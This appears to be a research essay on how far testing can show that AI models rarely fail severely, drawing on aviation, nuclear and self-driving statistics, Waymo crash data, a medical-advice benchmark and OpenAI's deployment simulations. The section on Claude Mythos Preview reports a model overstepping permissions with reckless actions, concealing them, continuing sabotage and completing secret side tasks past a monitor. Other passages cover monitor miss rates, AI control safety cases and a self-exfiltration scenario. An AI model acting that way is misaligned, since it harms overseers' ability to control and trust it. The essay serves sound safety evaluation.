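Targeted sampling and extrapolation are ways to learn more from a limited number of tests. Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear safety systems faced the same limits on testing decades before language models existed. Some concluded that no practical amount of testing can show that a very rare failure is rare enough, and that the remaining confidence has to come from other evidence, such as a system's design or its safeguards.

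### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails about once in 10 billion hours. If testers run n copies at once, the average wait for r failures is

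D = μ × r / n,

where μ is the average time to failure. With one copy, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed bugs as they found them. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

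They allowed one exception, for systems that run rarely and can be tested quickly. Software that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need about 1.3 years of testing. Some uses of AI resemble this exception, because a model might make only a few hundred high-stakes decisions a year and a developer can run thousands of tests in parallel. The exception does not cover a chatbot that answers millions of questions a day.

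### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian inference to consider what an observer should believe about a system that has never failed. The observer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. For an observer with no prior information, the chance that a system with t₀ failure-free hours will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀.

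The same reasoning works for n separate tests. Suppose the observer initially considers every failure rate p between 0 and 1 equally likely. A model with rate p passes n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, so after n passes the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next m tests also pass is the average of (1 − p)^m over that density:

Even a long run of tests without a severe failure gives limited assurance about a much larger deployment. Suppose a model completes n test runs without a severe failure, each run in testing and deployment independently has the same failure probability p, and all values of p from 0 to 1 were considered equally likely before testing. The probability that the next m runs are also free of severe failures is then ∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n + m) dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), with the integral taken from p = 0 to p = 1. After 10,000 tests without a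 severe failure, the probability of completing 1,000,000 deployment runs without one is about 1%. Under these assumptions, the probability is close to 1 only when m is much smaller than n, so testing alone cannot rule out rare severe failures in a deployment much larger than the test.

If a system has no severe failures in n independent tests, the chance that it also has none in m deployment uses is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), assuming a uniform prior on the failure rate and uses drawn from the same distribution as the tests. If m equals n, this chance is just over one half. For a 95% chance of no severe failures in deployment, n has to be about 19 times m.

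OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks with Astra produced no flags at severity level 4. An observer with no other information would give the next 54,218 tasks about an even chance of also producing none. At a million tasks a day, that many tasks take about 78 minutes. By the same reasoning, the chance of a whole day without a level 4 flag would be about 5%.

An observer with prior information can do better. In the general formula, the chance of another t failure-free hours is

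[(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)]^a,

where a and b describe the prior. If a is 1, b works like failure-free hours that the observer credits to the system before the test begins. The system then has an even chance of lasting another b + t₀ hours. Someone who wants that figure to be a million hours, but can test for only 1,000, has to credit the system with 999,000 hours in advance. Almost all of the final confidence then comes from the prior.

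Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software engineers could justify such strong priors. A developer's record is one possible source. But if all n of its previous products met the standard, an observer who started with no information should give the next product a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it, which is about 92% after ten successes. Combining a good record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect the improvement to be dramatic.

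Civil airliners are supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The standard is this strict because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years. The requirement leaves out software faults because aviation authorities concluded that no available method could measure them with enough confidence. They certify software on good engineering practice instead. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but also accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

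### How far a self-driving car has to drive

The best-known version of the argument comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula behind the rule of three, the number of miles without a death needed to show with 95% confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher is

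n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. Let H be the human death rate and λ the cars' lower rate. For 95% confidence and 80% power, the distance is

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]².

If the cars' rate is 20% below the human rate, the required distance is about 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842, the formula gives 5 billion miles, but a fleet that drove that far would have only a 50% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. If the cars' rate is only 5% below the human rate, the distance is 215 billion miles, which would take 100 cars nearly 10,000 years.

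Kalra and Paddock did the same calculations for less severe outcomes.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

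Testing can therefore give useful results about crashes long before it can give much evidence about deaths. The last row also underestimates the miles needed, because it treats the human rate as known and fixed. The US death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and comparing two uncertain rates takes more miles than comparing one with a fixed benchmark.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this kind of calculation uses a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula. The 5 billion figure does use the approximation, but it corresponds to about 43 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

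### What changes for AI models

OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra about two months apart, whereas a new car model may stay on sale for years. Each new language model starts with no failure-free tests, and its developer can only assume that the old model's results still apply. Littlewood and Strigini raised this problem for ordinary software, where there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time. Retraining a language model probably changes its behaviour in more places than repairing one line of code does.

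People who want a model to fail can choose its inputs, so an upper bound on the failure rate from a test that found no failures on ordinary prompts is weak evidence of how often the model would fail under deliberate misuse.

Adding safeguards is the usual remedy, but it helps less if the safeguards can fail for the same reason. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each one is wrong on one input in a million. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that testers cannot check the independence assumption at such low rates. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so different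 programmers get the same ones wrong.

An AI developer that uses one model to monitor another could have the same problem. Suppose an agent tries to do something severe in one task in 10,000, and its monitor misses 1% of such attempts on average. If the errors are independent, a severe action gets through once in a million tasks. But if the agent's attempts are mostly of a kind that is hard for the monitor to catch, and the monitor misses half of them, one gets through every 20,000 tasks. Testing the agent and monitor together could measure the combined rate directly, but showing that it is below one in a million would again take 3 million clean tests.

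### Adding prior evidence to test results

Bayesian methods can combine tests with other evidence, but few evaluators could defend a complete prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less, such as a stated confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least final confidence.

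After n tests with no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that counts as meeting the goal. It puts the rest just above p, the limit that the evaluator hopes to show the model is below, because clean tests are the weakest evidence against the unacceptable rates closest to that limit. By Bayes' theorem, the evaluator's confidence that the rate is below p is then

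θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's question. They took the human death rate as p and assumed that a company had tried to build cars 100 times safer. If the evaluators were already 90% confident that the company had succeeded, the formula gives

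n ≈ ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles,

a quarter of RAND's figure. If they were only 10% confident, they would need 476 million miles. The prior reduces the testing only for evaluators who are at least about 50% confident at the start.

The same formula works for an AI agent. A developer might want to show that the agent's severe failure rate is below one in a million. If the developer were already 90% confident that the rate is below one in 100 million, it would need about 750,000 tests without a severe failure, instead of 3 million. If it were only 10% confident, it would need about 5.2 million.

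One death during the car test would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, given the same 90% prior. With a death, the worst prior is one in which a car that met the goal would be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that the car did not meet it.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many miles an updated car must drive without a death. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million such miles. If the evaluators are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million of its own. If they are only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. The new version can need more miles because the evaluators had 90% confidence in the old version's design, but their only prior evidence about the new one is its resemblance to the old.

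### When more clean tests reduce confidence

All these calculations assume that test outcomes are independent and that the evaluators would notice a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets evaluators assign a probability to outcomes being correlated. In one example, evaluators are 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and they want to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. Clean tests raise their confidence at first, but after enough of them it starts to fall, because a very long clean run makes it more likely that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. METR had a similar concern about later models that seem much better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol.

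Confidence does not fall in this way if the system could be completely free of faults, but it still has a ceiling. Let θ be the prior confidence that there are no faults and φ (phi) the probability of positive correlation, meaning that failures tend to cluster. As the number of clean tests grows, the conservative confidence approaches

θ / [θ + (1 − p)φ].

With θ at 70% and φ at 10%, the ceiling is about 87.5%, however many tests the evaluators run. To reach 95%, they would need φ to be below about 3.7%, and they would have to justify that value with evidence about the tests themselves, such as how many planted failures the grader catches.

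### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence such as tests, design analysis and operating records. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference as one way to support a claim about a self-driving car's failure rate. According to the paper, high prior confidence could make the required mileage feasible, but each software version would still need some road testing.

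Many safety cases try to make extreme reliability unnecessary. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the surrounding system so that no single piece of complex software needs it, and keeping simple safety mechanisms separate from the main system. UK nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add other safeguards. Similarly, a coding agent might be allowed to delete files only after a separate system has backed them up. The safety case would then need evidence that the backups work and that the agent cannot delete them too.

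*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025), which the UK AI Security Institute helped to produce, considers an AI agent that works inside a company and might try to leak sensitive data. The evidence comes from an exercise in which a red team builds models that deliberately try to leak data. The case also depends on the claims that the red team brought out the models' full abilities, that the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as in the exercise, and that the developer extrapolated cautiously from the results. A second 2025 sketch from the institute, which relies on training models to debate each other, includes the claim that the deployment can tolerate some errors.

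Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it reviews safety cases before releasing models that reach certain dangerous capability levels, and that it was extending the practice to some large internal deployments. But the NAAIMES guide, which offers shared guidance on testing, does not cover how much weight to give a test that finds no failures alongside other evidence.

### What a weak bound can still decide

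Defenders of testing can reply that few decisions about AI depend on whether a failure happens once in a billion uses. 3,000 clean tests cannot show that failures are that rare, but they practically rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, because a model that failed that often would pass them all less than once in ten trillion attempts. They also put an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate, so a company giving an agent 10,000 similar tasks a year could expect at most about ten failures, which might be acceptable if its staff can reverse them.

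A developer can also keep learning after release. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence accumulates. Releasing a model in stages can limit how many severe failures occur before the developer responds, though it does not make the first one less likely over the whole deployment.

The prior evidence may also be less reliable than the tests it supplements. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A language model that gives advice may have no such system. Littlewood and Strigini complained that software engineers often made strong claims for their methods with little evidence, and a developer's claim to be 90% confident in its safety training could have the same weakness.

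"No prior information" can mean different things. The earlier calculation treated every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Another observer might treat each tenfold range of failure rates, from one in a billion to 1, as equally likely. After 54,218 clean tasks, this observer would put the chance of another 54,218 clean tasks at about 93%, compared with 50% in the earlier calculation. The test results don't show which assumption is right.

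Conservative Bayesian inference can make this dependence explicit. The table shows how confident an evaluator would have to be before the test to end up 95% confident after 54,218 tasks without a failure. The figures hold if the tests are independent, the grader catches every failure and the goal ε is far below the claimed limit.

| Claim about the failure rate | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
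| Below 1 in 10,000 | 8% |
| Below 1 in 20,000 | 56% |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 92% |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 94.7% |

For the claim of 1 in 10,000, most of the evaluator's confidence comes from the test, and even a sceptic could accept the result. For the claim of one in a million, the test raises the evaluator's confidence only from 94.7% to 95%. A developer could publish the prior confidence its claim requires and its evidence for that confidence, so readers could judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

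## Whether average scores and minor failures predict severe ones

Minor failures are the easiest evidence to add when a test is too small to measure severe ones. If models produced about 100 minor failures for every severe one, an evaluator could estimate the severe failure rate by dividing the minor failure rate by 100, using a test a hundredth of the size. A severity breakdown would then give almost no information beyond the overall failure rate. Minor failures might also be useful evidence if models with fewer of them usually had fewer severe ones too.

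### Heinrich's ratio

Safety engineers have argued since 1931 about whether minor accidents predict major ones. That year, Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company published *Industrial Accident Prevention*, in which he estimated that out of every 330 workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. Many safety managers concluded that preventing enough minor accidents would also prevent major ones.

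In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), safety consultant Fred Manuele reported that nobody could locate the records behind the ratio. Later editions of Heinrich's book also narrowed the ratio to accidents of the same kind happening to the same person. A worker who slips on the same wet step 330 times may well break a bone once, but a low rate of slips in a factory doesn't necessarily mean an explosion is unlikely.

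An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker investigated BP's American refineries and concluded in 2007 that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which have different causes from those accidents.

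National figures are also inconsistent with a fixed ratio. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses in private industry fell 44% between 2003 and 2019, from 5.0 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of fatal injuries fell only about 12%, from roughly 4.0 to 3.5 per 100,000 workers. Some of the gap may come from firms reporting fewer minor injuries, since a death is much harder to leave out of the records.

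Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore followed more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018). Sites with more low-severity injuries were more likely to have a death later, and more serious injuries were a stronger warning than less serious ones. But the shape of the triangle, meaning the ratio of injuries at each level, depended on how they divided injuries into levels. Minor accidents can therefore help identify a dangerous workplace, even though no fixed number of them corresponds to one death.

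### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars offer a cleaner comparison because Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has published its crashes at several severity levels next to estimates for human drivers on similar roads. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to cover without a death to match the human death rate.

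The counts below follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

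Minor and serious crashes both fell, so someone who watched only the injury rate would have been right that serious crashes fell but would have underestimated by how much. If serious crashes had also fallen by 82%, Waymo would have had about ten of them, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been less than 1%.

Among human drivers, the ratio of injury crashes to serious ones is fairly steady across cities. Waymo's human benchmarks imply 17 to 20 injury crashes for every serious one in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and about 29 in Atlanta. The five cities rank in the same order by injury crash rate as by serious crash rate. Waymo's own cars had about 61 injury crashes for every serious one. Because the ratio changed so much with the driver, a ratio measured on one AI model may not hold for the next.

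Part of the change comes from the mix of crash types. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the expected number (15 instead of 404), while its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below (88 instead of 169). Intersection crashes also tend to be more violent. Among human drivers, there were about 60 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes at intersections, but only about 34 for every 100 in rear-end collisions. Rear-end collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

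Some of the drop in severity could also come from Waymo's cars crashing on slower streets, rather than from how well they drive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), half of Waymo's crashes in the study were on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% for human drivers.

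Differences in reporting could bias the figures either way. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that aren't reported to the police, but it doesn't do this for serious crashes. If some of those also go unreported, Waymo's true reduction is larger. But Waymo's own count may be missing some serious crashes, because it counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it and lists the crash as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. With five serious crashes instead of three, the reduction would be 91%.

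The IIHS study also looked at less severe crashes, and ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for Austin, which cover a longer period, show 84% fewer injury crashes and no serious ones. Someone who judged the Austin service only by its overall crash rate would have thought it slightly worse than human drivers.

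### Which levels became clear first

The less severe outcomes produced reliable results much sooner. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars had driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, with 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, both statistically significant reductions. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time.

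Even a fleet with no crashes must drive a minimum distance before its record can show that it is safer than human drivers. If human drivers would have had μ crashes over the same distance, an equally safe fleet has none with probability e^(−μ). This probability falls below 2.5%, the usual limit on one side of a two-sided test, once μ reaches about 3.7. At human crash rates in Atlanta, that takes about 0.6 million miles for injury crashes, 1.3 million for airbag crashes and 17 million for serious crashes. In Austin, the fleet had no serious crashes over 21 million miles, against roughly 3.6 expected for human drivers, which is just short of the 3.7 needed.

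For all cities together, the estimate for injury crashes also settled before the one for serious crashes. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 82% after 170 million miles and still 82% after 220 million and 271 million. Over the same updates, the reduction in serious crashes rose from 92% to 94% to 95%. An earlier peer-reviewed study, described in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, estimated the reduction in serious crashes at 85% after 56 million miles, which would have been based on about two crashes. In June 2025, Waymo changed its public figures to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025).

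So for most of this period, the injury rate was the better guide to whether Waymo's cars were safer, though it understated how much safer they were. Both rates depend on the same driving software, and better perception or more caution prevents crashes of every kind.

### Medical advice

Language models fit this pattern less closely. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested whether models that score well on ordinary benchmarks also give safer medical advice. They built 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, from real messages in which a primary care doctor at Stanford asked a specialist for advice. For these cases they listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.

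Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale that combined its benefit with the harm it could do. The test counts an error when a model recommends something harmful or leaves out something the patient needs. An error is severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating, which makes the severe category fairly resistant to one unusually strict rater.

A 2026 revision added 1,000 variants of the cases, with details changed that shouldn't affect the advice. In that revision, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the main systems tested, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The grader, a language model, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but it often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it, so some of the omissions may be less serious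 than they look.

The original version covered 31 models and compared their safety scores with their scores on other benchmarks. Safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Scores on MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, had no significant correlation with safety and were significantly related only to restraint, a measure of how well a model avoids unnecessary or harmful recommendations.

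A correlation of 0.61 is useful but weak for choosing a product. If the scores follow a roughly bell-shaped pattern, the chance that the better of two models on GPQA is also the safer one is

1/2 + arcsin(0.61)/π ≈ 0.71.

Someone choosing between two models by their science scores would pick the less safe one about three times in ten. The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only 31 models, with a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.79.

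Reducing one kind of error can also increase the other. OpenAI's models tended to recommend less, with o3-mini scoring highest of any model on restraint, but as a group they were less safe and less complete than the other models. Wu and colleagues then changed the instructions for two models so that they recommended more. GPT-5, which had been cautious, became safer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a lot, became less safe. Safety was highest at a middle level of restraint, so fewer unnecessary recommendations could mean better or worse advice.

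The revised benchmark includes a "Do Nothing" reference, an imaginary doctor who never recommends anything. It has the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, worse than any model the researchers evaluated. It would have ranked first if the benchmark had counted only errors of commission, which are easy to see in an answer, because it makes none.

General benchmark scores are related to severe errors because more capable models know more medicine and so miss less. But severe errors also depend on how cautious a developer has made a model, which a general benchmark doesn't measure. The severe errors in this evidence occur in 3% to 25% of cases, and a model's general ability probably predicts errors that common better than an error it makes once in 10,000 cases.

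### A better-behaved model that may carry more risk

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest claim by a developer that a model's average behaviour can improve while its worst-case risk rises. Anthropic released the model to a limited group of customers in April 2026. In the system card, it described the model as its best-aligned so far (aligned models behave as their developer intends) on essentially every dimension it could measure, by a significant margin. In the same passage, Anthropic said the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models to date.

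Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because people hire experts for harder climbs. Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at software engineering and cybersecurity, and Anthropic's staff gave it wider permissions and checked on it less often. When it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

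The arithmetic is simple. If Q is the number of tasks, p the failure rate and s the average harm per failure, then

expected harm = Q × p × s.

Suppose a new model fails a third as often as the old one, but people give it twice as many tasks and each failure does five times as much harm because the model can reach more systems. The expected harm then rises by a factor of 2 × 5 / 3, or about 3.3. A test that measures only the failure rate would show a large improvement.

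Anthropic publishes no such numbers for Q and s, and its conclusion that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models" is a judgement. The rarest behaviour was the model being dishonest about a reckless action or trying to make one harder to notice, which Anthropic's automated monitoring found in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. At two in a million, an evaluator would need about 1.5 million completions for a 95% chance of seeing one case.

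Two details weaken the contrast. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, before some of the most effective changes to its training, so the released version may be better at its worst as well as on average. Early versions also did badly on some tests of ordinary behaviour, which means there were some warning signs. In one test, an outside group had an early version continue AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, and it was more than twice as likely as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, to keep the sabotage going.

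Anthropic also relies on minor failures to argue that the risk is low. It reasons that if one of its earlier models had been pursuing harmful goals of its own, smaller failures would have appeared along the way, and it saw none that suggested this. The argument resembles Heinrich's, but it applies only to models that aren't capable enough to hide the smaller failures. Anthropic gives the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger than between earlier releases. In one test of whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate on long transcripts rose from about 0% to 3.8%.

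Whether small failures warn of severe ones also depends on how much of the model's behavior the problem affects. If a model had harmful goals that influenced most of its actions, testers would have many chances to notice. A model that behaves badly only in a few unusual situations could pass almost every test, because it behaves safely in all the others. Anthropic considers widespread problems more dangerous, but narrow ones harder to find before release.

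The usefulness of an average also depends on the type of harm: it is a reasonable measure of harms that build up over many acts, but a poor measure of harms that take only one. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model quietly does poor work on safety research. It would have to do this very often to cause much damage, and the more often it did so, the more likely someone would be to notice. In another, a model sets up an unauthorized copy of itself outside the company's monitoring. It would have to do this only once, and the known recklessness could conceivably lead to it if the model were trying to get around a permissions limit.

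The reckless actions seem to share a cause with milder ones, since Anthropic describes both as attempts to get past an obstacle and finish the task. The difference between models was how much damage one attempt could do. A developer could keep using minor workarounds as a warning of severe ones while the model's permissions and abilities stayed about the same, but each more capable release would make that warning less reliable.

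### A study across models

Nobody has published a test of whether minor failures predict rare severe ones across a large set of AI models. The existing comparisons involve too few severe failures to settle the question. OpenAI's monitor flagged fewer cases at both low and high severity for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, but only 107 of those flags were serious. A defence for GPT-4o mini lowered the attack success rate while the worst outcomes became more common, but there were only four of those outcomes in total.

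The smallest useful test of whether minor failures predict severe ones compares two models. Suppose a new model makes half as many minor failures as the old one, and the evaluator wants to know whether severe failures also halved or stayed the same. The old model should account for two-thirds of all severe failures if they halved, and half if they didn't change. Distinguishing these cases with 80% power takes about 65 severe failures, or about 33 from each model if the rate hasn't changed. Smaller differences take more, such as about 300 severe failures to show that severe failures halved when minor ones fell by only 30%.

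Comparing two models can't show whether the relation holds in general. To test that, an evaluator would run many models on the same tasks with the same permissions, calculate each model's minor and severe failure rates, and correlate the logarithms of the two rates. The minor rate has to exclude severe failures, because counting them in both rates would itself produce a correlation.

The severe rates will be noisy, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is. If v is the variance of the true severe rates between models, on the logarithmic scale, and each model has about k severe failures, the correlation that the evaluator should expect to see is about

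r × √( v / (v + 1/k) ),

where r is the true correlation. Suppose models typically differ from the average by a factor of about two, so that v is about 0.49. With ten severe failures per model, a true correlation of 0.9 would look like 0.82, and one of 0.6 would look like 0.55.

A correlation near 0.9 would make minor failures a reasonable stand-in for severe ones when comparing models, while 0.6 would be about as weak as the relation between science scores and medical safety. The number of models needed to tell two correlations apart, r₁ and r₂, with 80% power is about

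n = 3 + [ 2.8 / (artanh r₁ − artanh r₂) ]²,

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which puts correlations on a scale where their random error is nearly constant. For 0.82 and 0.55, this gives about 30 models, or 300 severe failures in all. If one task in 1,000 fails severely, that means 10,000 tasks per model. At one in 10,000 it means 100,000 per model and 3 million altogether.

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so 30 models from three companies would provide less evidence than 30 independent ones. No single developer has 30 current models, and developers rarely test each other's models on their own private records of real tasks. A government institute or an industry consortium would be better placed to run the study.

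Grading errors could ruin the study. In the earlier example, the grader wrongly rated 8% of lesser failures as severe, and only about 11% of its severe flags were correct. The severe counts would then mostly be a fixed share of the minor ones, so the study would find a nearly perfect correlation even if real severe failures were unrelated to minor ones. People would have to check every severe flag before anyone calculated a correlation. With 300 real severe failures and that error rate, they would have about 2,700 flags to read.

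The evaluator should also fit the line to older models first, then test whether it predicts the severe failure rates of newer, more capable ones. If it does, minor failures could serve as a warning for the next release. Running the new models again with wider permissions would show how much this relationship changes when a failure can do more damage.

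## Whether test samples resemble real use

A failure rate measured on test tasks applies to real use only if the test tasks resemble real ones. If they don't, running more tests narrows the confidence interval without correcting the error. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a million tasks with no internet connection and sees no severe failures. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. If one real task in 1,000 does connect the agent to the internet, and the agent fails severely in a tenth of those, the true rate is at least 1 in 10,000, about 33 times the bound.

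In general, the failure rate in real use is

p = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ,

where wᵢ is the share of real use that happens under condition i, and pᵢ is the failure rate under that condition. Running more tests improves the estimates of pᵢ for conditions the test includes. It says nothing about the shares, or about conditions the test leaves out.

### Replaying recorded conversations

A developer with records of real use can sample from them instead of guessing the shares. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an older model, deletes everything after each message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and model graders measure how often each known kind occurs.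 After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check how accurate the predictions were.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files. The results therefore describe only part of real use, and probably the part where a model can do the least damage.

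According to OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a prediction of 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the predictions for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

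| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 after release | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting facts it had reasoned were untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

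The simulation correctly predicted that misstatements about tools would triple. It also predicted a large drop in the calculator behaviour, but that behaviour became three times as common. The prediction was 21 times too low. Across all 20 behaviours, 12 predictions were too low and 7 were too high.

Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and Williams and colleagues found no support for their preregistered hypothesis that it would be more accurate on average. It was more useful for the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half, where it was closer on 8. Developers most need to know about such changes before release.

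OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The five cases that only the simulation got right all involved extremism or violent wrongdoing. In the three about extremism, no model had failed any of the difficult prompts, so they couldn't predict a change.

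### The rarest behaviour the method can measure

OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a million replies would contain only about five cases, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about a third of the estimate to more than twice the estimate. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 19 million replies.

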